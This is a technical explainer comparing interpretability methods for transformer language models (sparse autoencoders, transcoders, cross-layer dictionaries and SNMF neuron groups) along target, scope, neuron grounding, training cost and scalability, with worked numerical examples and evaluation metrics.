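# How interpretability methods differ: activations targeted, layers covered, link to neurons, training and scale

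## What is being compared, and on which five axes?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by breaking it into parts that people can understand. For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes thousands of numbers at each layer, and anyone who has the model's weights can easily record them. Deciding how to divide those numbers into units is harder. Some researchers train a second network to find the units. Others assemble them from groups of the model's own neurons, and several papers since 2025 have gone back to single neurons, which most of the field had set aside. The methods examine different parts of the model and need very different amounts of computation, so a comparison has to start by describing those parts.

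### Inside one layer

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. The model first turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention comes first and carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows, and processes each position separately. Neither overwrites what is already there, so the stream after a layer is a plain sum:

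new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers.

Most of the disagreement between the methods concerns the MLP, which contains a wide row of neurons. Each neuron i turns the incoming vector h into one number, its activation aᵢ, and multiplies a fixed output direction vᵢ by that number. Adding up all the neurons gives the MLP's output:

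MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

In early transformers a neuron had one set of input weights, followed by a simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most current models use a gated form with two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ:

aᵢ = φ(gᵢ · h) × (uᵢ · h)

Here φ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The most common variant is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use, according to *Prox* (2026). Google's Gemma models use a similar variant, GeGLU (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). Gating matters when interpreting neurons because uᵢ · h can be negative, so the same neuron can push along vᵢ on some texts and against it on others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

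Researchers can record two vectors from an MLP layer, and the two are easy to confuse. The MLP activations are the numbers aᵢ, one per neuron. The MLP output is the sum Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, which has the same length as the residual stream. The activation vector is typically about four times longer, so the final projection loses information. Many patterns of neuron activity give the same output, so nobody can tell from the output alone which neurons produced it.

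At least some of the neurons' bad reputation comes from confusing their activations with the coordinates of the MLP output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work compared learned features with these output coordinates and treated them as the neuron baseline. When they looked for circuits (small sets of units that account for a behaviour) for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

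### Neurons, directions and superposition

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the choice of vector makes such a difference because the activations have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives their individual coordinates a special role.

Rotating the residual stream mixes its coordinates, but the model still computes the same function if every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to match. Coordinate 17 of the stream is therefore just one of infinitely many possible directions, and the same is true of coordinates in the MLP output. Rotating the activations inside the MLP can change the function, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive the values (1, −1), they output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1,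 −1) instead of (1, 0), so the computation depends on the neuron axes.

Trained models don't fit this argument perfectly, because a few coordinates of the residual stream take on extreme values, up to twenty times larger than the others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed these values to Adam, the optimiser that trains most such models, because it adjusts each weight separately. When they trained models with random rotations inserted around the stream, the extreme values disappeared from it and performance stayed essentially the same. A transformer evidently doesn't need preferred axes in its residual stream, even if ordinary training leaves traces of some.

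A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron stands for, but neurons are often active for several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

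The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* using small artificial networks. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, with each concept having its own direction in the space of activations. Because there are more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so when one concept is active, others appear weakly active too. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse (rarely present), because two overlapping concepts are then seldom present together.

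*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two concepts share a single number h. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and store h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present, since they cancel and both seem absent. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, that happens once in 10,000 tokens. The nonlinearity is essential because a linear readout recovers at most half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are.

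Superposition and polysemanticity are different, and the difference shaped later research. A model could store two concepts in perpendicular directions that each lie at 45 degrees to two neurons. Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the directions don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate polysemanticity by training models with activity so sparse that superposition could not arise, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

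Their explanation uses a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours a neuron that fires for two contexts.

If redesigning a model does not make its neurons readable, researchers can leave the model unchanged and look for better units after training. They train a separate network on the model's activations to obtain a dictionary, which is a set of features. A feature is a unit with a rule for when it is active and a direction that it writes or represents. The dictionary can hold many more features than the layer has neurons (Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons), and training penalises the use of many features at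 once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dates the move from single neurons to dictionaries to late 2023. By 2024, Anthropic had trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4.

### The families of methods

The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reproduce the activations it reads while keeping few features active. A transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and learns to predict its output, so it approximates the layer's computation and can replace the layer. In the simplest arrangement, each layer has its own transcoder, called a per-layer transcoder.

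Cross-layer dictionaries span several layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as having features that read MLP inputs and are trained jointly to predict contributions to the MLP outputs of all downstream layers. A crosscoder uses one set of features to read and reconstruct activations from several layers or several models.

Neuron-group methods look for sets of the model's own neurons that tend to be active together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) does this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), which splits a table of one layer's neuron activations into weighted groups of neurons and a record of how strongly each group is active on each input. Arora and colleagues score the existing neurons by their effect on the model's output and keep those with the largest effects, without constructing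 new units.

### Five questions to ask of any method

The first axis is the *target*, meaning which activations the method reads and what it must reproduce. An SAE on the residual stream covers everything that has accumulated there, including what attention brought in from other positions. An SAE on the MLP activations covers one layer's neurons, and a transcoder covers the step from an MLP's input to its output. A researcher can look in the residual stream to check whether a model represents that a text is in French. A transcoder or the neurons themselves are a more natural place to look for the MLP computation that put that information there.

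*Scope* is whether the method treats one layer at a time or all of them together. Each layer adds to a shared stream, so a piece of information can remain there through many layers, and a method that treats each layer separately may list it again at every one.

*Neuron grounding* is how directly a feature can be written in terms of the model's own neurons. This is trivial for a single neuron, and a neuron group is by construction a weighted list of neurons. A transcoder feature has its own input and output weights, and whether they resemble those of any neuron has to be measured. A residual-stream SAE feature is even further removed from individual neurons, because neurons and attention in many earlier layers may have contributed to it. The axis matters because neurons are certainly part of the model, while a learned feature belongs to a second network that approximates it.

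Another axis is *training required*, meaning what researchers must optimise, and on how much data, before they have any features. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors recorded from 512 neurons. SNMF fits two matrices to a sample of activations. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no further training, and the attribution method that Arora and colleagues prefer scores them with one backward pass (the computation that gives the gradients).

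The last axis, *scalability*, is how large a model and how many features a method can handle. A method may be able to scale further than anyone has tried. Dictionaries have already been used on very large models. For SNMF, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports features competitive with those of SAEs in small-scale tests but few systematic comparisons at large scale, so its scalability remains an open question.

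None of these axes ranks the methods by itself, because whether a position on an axis is a strength depends on what someone wants to find out. Single neurons do best on grounding and the amount of training required, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders have features for specific two-word phrases that neurons almost never isolate. In another test from the same experiments, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original when they kept only the most active neurons and added one trained linear correction than when they used transcoders. A dictionary that spans every layer has wider scope than one that covers a single layer, but it takes more training.

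### How researchers score features

Two numbers accompany almost every dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active per token. A low L0 means a short list for a person to read, and according to Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, most work stays between 20 and 200. Reconstruction error, or FVU (fraction of variance unexplained), is the share of the target activations' variance that the method fails to reproduce:

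FVU = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ ‖y − ȳ‖²

where y is the true activation vector, ŷ the method's version of it and ȳ the average vector, with both sums running over many tokens. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Worse than 1 is possible too: Shabalin and Piotrowski measured it when they kept only the strongest neurons of Gemma 3 4B and made no correction.

More active features make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison of FVU holds L0 fixed. Even then, good scores on both prove little. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a separate feature for every activation vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. FVU also treats all errors alike, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on them. Many studies therefore also measure how much the next-token predictions shift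 when the reconstruction replaces the original, often using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

Neither number measures whether a person can understand the features. There are millions of them, too many to check by hand, so researchers use language models instead, which is called automated interpretability scoring. The method goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a cheaper open-source version for SAE features. They record where each feature is active across 10 million tokens of text. They then give a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked,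 and it writes a description. A scoring model uses that description to predict which of a set of other passages activate the feature. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

A description's score depends on the test used and on which passages the describing model sees. OpenAI's original method, simulation, had the model predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. Paulo and colleagues introduced variants including *detection*, in which the scorer judges whole passages, and *fuzzing*, in which it judges whether the right tokens are marked. A description that names the right word but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Descriptions based on only the strongest examples are crisp but fail on weaker activations, while those based on examples from the whole range can be too vague to be useful. The choice of examples also affects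 comparisons between neurons and learned features. On a related test, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two about equally interpretable at their strongest activations, but neurons were clearly less interpretable when weaker activations were included.

Most of these scores concern the texts that activate a feature, but its effect on the model's output can be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and concluded that a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, is not meaningful. In an experiment by Korznikov and co-authors, described by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose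 feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

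## Which activations does a trained dictionary read, and what must it reproduce?

Every trained dictionary reads an input and learns to reproduce a target. An SAE's target is the same vector it reads, while a transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and its target is that layer's output. An SAE and a transcoder can have the same number of features, the same rule for choosing the active ones and the same training data, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the target.

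### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, then turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has one entry per feature and is usually many times longer than x. Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc holds the pattern that activates feature i, and column i of the decoder matrix W_dec holds the feature's direction dᵢ. The reconstruction is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

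‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The function σ determines which features count as active. Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used ReLU and penalised the sum of the activations. This penalty reduces the number of active features, but it also lowers the activations of those that remain, a side effect Shi and colleagues call shrinkage. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its correct activation is a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when the learned activation f is a − λ/2, so the feature is too weak whenever it is active.

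TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, leave values above it unchanged and set the others to zero. Their training penalises the number of active features, regardless of how strongly each one activates. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves that number unchanged, so the exact gradient is useless and training relies on an approximate one.

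Suppose four features have the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.0 before σ. ReLU keeps the three positive ones. TopK with K = 2 keeps the first two, and so does JumpReLU if every threshold is 0.5. If the values on the next token are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0, TopK still keeps two features, but JumpReLU keeps only one. JumpReLU can therefore use more features on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones.

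*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU for a public collection of more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. It reports that human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design about equally interpretable, so the choice of σ seems to affect reconstruction more than interpretability. Some features also die during training, meaning they stop activating on any input. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of a dictionary can die without countermeasures, but an extra loss term that gives dead features something to fit reduced this to 7% in a TopK SAE with 16 million features.

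### Where researchers attach SAEs

The same equations work on any vector inside the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Bricken and colleagues used a fourth site, the MLP activations, where each feature direction is a list of weights on neurons.

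When Lieberum and colleagues put SAE reconstructions back into the running model, those on the residual stream damaged its next-token predictions more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even though the fraction of unexplained variance was roughly comparable. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for the newer Gemma 3 models. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture, probably correctly, that this happens because one layer's output is only a small part of the stream. If an MLP output has a tenth the norm of the stream it joins, a 20% error in the output is an error of only about 2% in the stream, whereas a 20% error in the stream itself passes to every later layer in full. A residual-stream SAE can therefore look worse than an MLP-output SAE on prediction loss simply because errors at its site affect the model more.

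The sites also carry different kinds of information. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error for the attention SAE rises with token position over about the first 100 tokens, then nearly levels off. For the MLP SAE, it peaks at around the tenth token and then slowly falls. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that attention carries more information when it has a long context to draw on, whereas MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as detecting short phrases.

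These SAEs minimise squared error wherever they are attached, which gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses those directions. Braun and co-authors, whose experiments Shi and colleagues describe, instead put the reconstruction into the model and trained the SAE to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original, sometimes with an extra loss term for activations in later layers. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while the variant with the extra term used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, so most of the 593 features described something with little effect on behaviour.

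These end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the baseline's increase in loss at the same L0. However, when Braun and co-authors trained on output probabilities alone, different random seeds produced different features, and the reconstructed activations led to the right output through different computations in the later layers. Matching the output evidently doesn't constrain those computations enough. McDougall and colleagues combine the two targets by training on reconstruction first, then briefly fine-tuning a few dictionaries on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence.

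### How a transcoder differs

A transcoder keeps the form of the SAE equations but reads the MLP's input h and compares its result with the MLP's output:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first detailed study of transcoders, which others had already proposed. A transcoder with ReLU is itself an MLP with one hidden layer. It has many more units than the original MLP, but few are active at once.

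Each transcoder feature has an encoder row that describes a pattern in the MLP's input and a decoder column that describes a contribution to its output. In an SAE, both lie in the same space, and Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They don't initialize transcoders this way because an input pattern that triggers an MLP need not resemble the resulting output.

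Researchers can test a transcoder feature without removing the original MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes changing the feature activations from f to f′ and adding W_dec(f′ − f) to the MLP's real output. The output keeps whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and only the change in the chosen features affects the model.

Part of what an MLP does may be close to linear, and a sparse dictionary is a wasteful way to describe a linear map because it has to keep features active just to pass information through. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. With a TopK activation and x as the MLP input, it computes

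f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

Here f(x) is the predicted output, W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder, and W_skip is a dense matrix. Training can start with W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output, so the initial prediction is the same for every token.

McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders on Gemma 3 with and without the skip connection. The skip connection lowered the reconstruction error at a given L0, and on an example prompt, fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis. However, W_skip is active on every token and is not divided into features, so whatever it computes is missing from the list of features that a person reads.

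### A worked example

Take an MLP with two inputs and two neurons. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₂ − 2), and each writes to its own output axis. If the input is (3, 1), neuron 1 gives 3 and neuron 2 gives ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is (3, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the possible dictionaries then face these tasks:

| Dictionary | Reads | Must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream before the MLP | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
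| SAE on the MLP activations | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| SAE on the MLP output | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| SAE on the residual stream after the MLP | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Transcoder | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

An SAE on the stream before the MLP must encode both numbers in (3, 1), although the MLP doesn't use the 1. The MLP then adds its output, (3, 0), so the stream holds (6, 1). An SAE on this later stream cannot separate the 6 into the 3 that was already there and the 3 this layer added. An SAE on the MLP output needs only one feature, with activation 3 and a direction along the first axis, but it doesn't show what caused the 3.

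Suppose neuron 1 computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead. On the input (3, 1), the MLP would still output (3, 0), and the same feature of the MLP-output SAE would reconstruct it perfectly. On (3, 2), the original neuron outputs 3 and the altered one outputs 4, but the SAE can represent either value just as easily. A transcoder has to predict these different values from the same input, so training pushes its encoder towards x₁ for the original MLP and towards x₁ + x₂ − 1 for the altered one.

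The transcoder feature for the original MLP is identical to neuron 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of real models, a substantial fraction of the active features align closely with single neurons.

If x₁ in this example is positive on every token, neuron 1 acts linearly, so a skip transcoder can copy x₁ to the output through W_skip with no active features. On the input (3, 1), its L0 drops from 1 to 0 and its prediction is still exact, but its features no longer show that the 3 in the output comes from x₁.

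### Following a computation through an MLP

Researchers who trace circuits want to know how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. With SAEs, the path between them runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the input. In the worked example, a small change to x₂ has no effect on the output at (3, 1), but at (3, 3) it passes straight through. Someone who measured only at (3, 1) would wrongly conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

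Transcoders split the connection into two factors. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and eⱼ the encoder row of the later one. The activation fᵢ changes with the text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ comes from the weights and is the same on every input. Researchers can therefore look up which earlier features are able to excite a given feature without choosing any example texts. Multiplying eⱼ by the model's vectors for individual tokens similarly gives a list of tokens that excite it directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top entries were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggests a feature for Eastern European surnames.

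Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such information reveals by trying to work out what some features respond to without reading the texts that activate them. They traced one feature in GPT-2 Small back to a semicolon at the current position and, at earlier positions, to an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

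This arithmetic describes the transcoder, and Shi and colleagues point out how much one must assume to apply it to the model. Nobody has derived a bound on how the transcoder's approximation error affects the attributions. The formula also applies only when feature j is already active, so a large contribution from i doesn't prove that i activated j.

### Does the target change which features a dictionary finds?

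Nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model, so a dictionary with low reconstruction error may still have learned the wrong ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose correct features are known by design and trained it on simple children's stories. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token. With so few active, each neuron becomes specialised. Descriptions of the neurons written by a language model predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing.

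The output of such an MLP is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. They then matched each neuron's true output vector to the closest direction in each dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

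| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder's similarity of 0.709 was 52.6% higher, but still well short of full recovery. Chance alone gives roughly 0.25, the similarity of the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions.

This result is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the output it must reproduce and only has to compress it, which it could do perfectly with a decoder that holds the neurons' true output vectors. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the SAE can reach a low error with directions that help reconstruction but that the model does not use. A transcoder has to predict the output from the input across many texts, which rules out more of these false solutions.

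The transcoder may have done better because it has the same form as the MLP it was imitating. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by changing the number of active features to 4 and to 16, and by using two other ways of enforcing sparsity, with three random seeds each. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with four active features. These tests only partly address the concern, because they change how active units are chosen but the target is still an MLP whose output comes from a few ReLU neurons, which is close to the assumption built into a transcoder. The MLPs of ordinary models have many neurons active at once, and most now use gated neurons.

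The transcoders' advantage is much smaller on a large image generator. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures and training set-ups on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns text prompts into images. They again had both kinds of dictionary produce the MLP output, and compared the two at an early, a middle and a late block, separately for the image and text parts of the network. The transcoders matched or modestly outperformed the SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness. This experiment can't show whether the transcoders' features are also more correct, because nobody knows the true units of FLUX.

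The earlier language-model comparisons contradict each other. Dunefsky and colleagues trained MLP-output SAEs and transcoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, inserted each into its model and measured the increase in prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at the same L0 on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. Lieberum and colleagues trained one set of transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and found that, at a fixed L0, they increased the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did.

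Dunefsky and colleagues chose their learning rate by testing it on transcoders and then used it for SAEs too, and they acknowledge that other settings might have let the SAEs outperform the transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues list several explanations for the disagreement. Transcoders may work less well on larger models or on gated MLPs, which Gemma 2 has and GPT-2 does not. JumpReLU and other newer training methods may help SAEs more than transcoders. They also leave open the possibility of a programming error in one of the two projects. The two experiments can't separate these explanations because they differ in model, activation function and training recipe all at once.

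Prediction loss is also an uneven comparison between transcoders and MLP-output SAEs. The original MLP still runs when researchers insert an SAE, which only compresses the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP. A transcoder that matches an SAE's loss has therefore done more, and one with slightly higher loss may still be the better choice for someone who wants to replace the layer.

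Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. However, 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. The different training targets would explain this gap. Both dictionaries read the MLP's input, but the SAE had to reconstruct that input, including which token was present, while the transcoder needed to represent the token only if doing so helped predict the MLP's output. Still, 50 features per method from a single layer is weak evidence.

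Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons on one specific behaviour of GPT-2 Small, which tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only the transcoder features or neurons of one MLP layer whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features preserved the behaviour better. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the complete transcoder did not recover the original model's full performance.

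### What happens to attention

A transcoder covers only the MLP, but much of the information an MLP works on arrived through attention. An attention head computes weights that determine how much to take from each earlier position (the attention pattern), and it copies transformed information from those positions to the current one.

Circuit analysis with transcoders accounts for the information that attention heads copy from earlier positions. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate how much an earlier position contributes to a feature by multiplying the head's attention weight by how well the copied information matches the feature's encoder row. They used this to trace the citation feature back to a surname and a year. But they take the attention pattern as given, so they do not explain why the head attended to the surname. McDougall and colleagues explain that holding attention patterns fixed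 makes the direct connections between transcoder features linear and much easier to analyse.

A residual-stream SAE mixes attention's contribution with everything else, so researchers who want to isolate it train SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector, before the layer's final projection, and trains a single SAE on it. A feature can then be spread over several heads, and each head's contribution can be measured from the feature's decoder weights. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that matches images with text, instead gives each head its own encoder to keep features from mixing the heads. It then predicts the attention layer's contribution to the residual stream from all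 the encoders together. This second design is a transcoder, but its inputs are still the heads' outputs, which are computed after the attention pattern, so neither method explains the pattern itself.

Explaining the pattern requires features at two positions. The weight that a head gives to an earlier position s, as seen from the current position t, depends on a score that multiplies a linear function of the stream at t by a linear function of the stream at s. If a dictionary expresses both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

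score(t, s) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(s) × (W_Q dᵢ · W_K dⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's own weight matrices. This leaves out constants and the adjustments that many models make for position. A large term means that feature i at the current position made the head attend to feature j at the earlier one.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines this kind of analysis with a sparse replacement for attention, called Lorsa, and with transcoders for the MLPs. In a two-layer model, the combination gave a clear graph of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The two-layer model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour involving transcoder features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains attention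 patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a particular prompt.

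## How do neuron-group methods build features out of neurons?

A sparse autoencoder can place a feature in any direction that helps reconstruction, even one that involves thousands of neurons. Neuron-group methods use only combinations of the model's own neurons. Most can still handle polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that responds to several concepts can belong to several groups, and the other active neurons show which concept is present.

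### Factoring one layer's activations

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva apply semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) to one MLP layer at a time. They run text through the model and record the layer's neuron activations at every token. Each token becomes one column of a matrix A, which has one row per neuron. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

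A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a neuron group, written as a list of weights on the layer's neurons. Y has one row per group and one column per token, and each entry is a coefficient that gives the group's strength at that token. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance.

Take a layer with three neurons and two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Token 1 contains only the first group, token 2 only the second, and token 3 contains both, so its activations are the sum of the two groups:

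| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coefficient of group 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation of neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation of neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation of neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neuron 2 belongs to both groups. Its activation is 1 on both token 1 and token 2, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which group is present. The activations of neurons 1 and 3 distinguish the two groups.

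Classical nonnegative matrix factorization allows no negative numbers, so it can only build an image by adding things together, and it tends to find parts such as eyes and noses. MLP activations are often negative, so SNMF lets the weights in Z take either sign and requires only Y to be nonnegative. This makes SNMF a little less additive than the classical method, since a negative weight in one group can cancel a positive weight in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an earlier use of the idea on transformers, a 2021 study that factored the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, in a similar way.

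Fitting alternates between the two matrices. With Y fixed, the best Z has a closed form, which is ordinary least squares plus a small constant λ that keeps the inverse stable:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

With Z fixed, the other step multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that cannot be negative, so Y stays nonnegative:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and [ ]₊ and [ ]₋ are the positive and negative parts of a matrix. If nothing is negative, as in the example, the factor is the square root of a group's overlap with the real activations divided by its overlap with the current reconstruction. If the current coefficients for token 3 are 2 and 1, the reconstruction is (4, 3, 3). The first group's overlap with this reconstruction is 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11, and its overlap with the real activations (2, 2, 3) is 6. The update therefore lowers the first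 coefficient from 2 to 2 × √(6/11), about 1.48. At the correct coefficients, the two overlaps are equal and the update changes nothing.

To stop a group from having some weight on every neuron, at each step Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so each group has about 143. In GPT-2 Small, whose layers are much smaller, they keep 5%.

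A group z lives among the neurons, but the matrix of the MLP's output directions, W_V, turns it into a direction in the residual stream:

f = W_V z = Σⱼ zⱼ vⱼ

In the example, the first group writes 2v₁ + v₂ and the second writes v₂ + 3v₃. Since this step is linear, the MLP's output on token 3 is exactly the sum of the two. A researcher can therefore find a group's neurons, the texts that contain the group, and its effect on the stream without training anything else.

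Each row of Y shows which texts define a group. In Llama 3.1 8B, one group was strongest on forms of the word "resonate". Another responded to text about implementing or establishing something, such as a curfew or a code, and a third to text about historical records.

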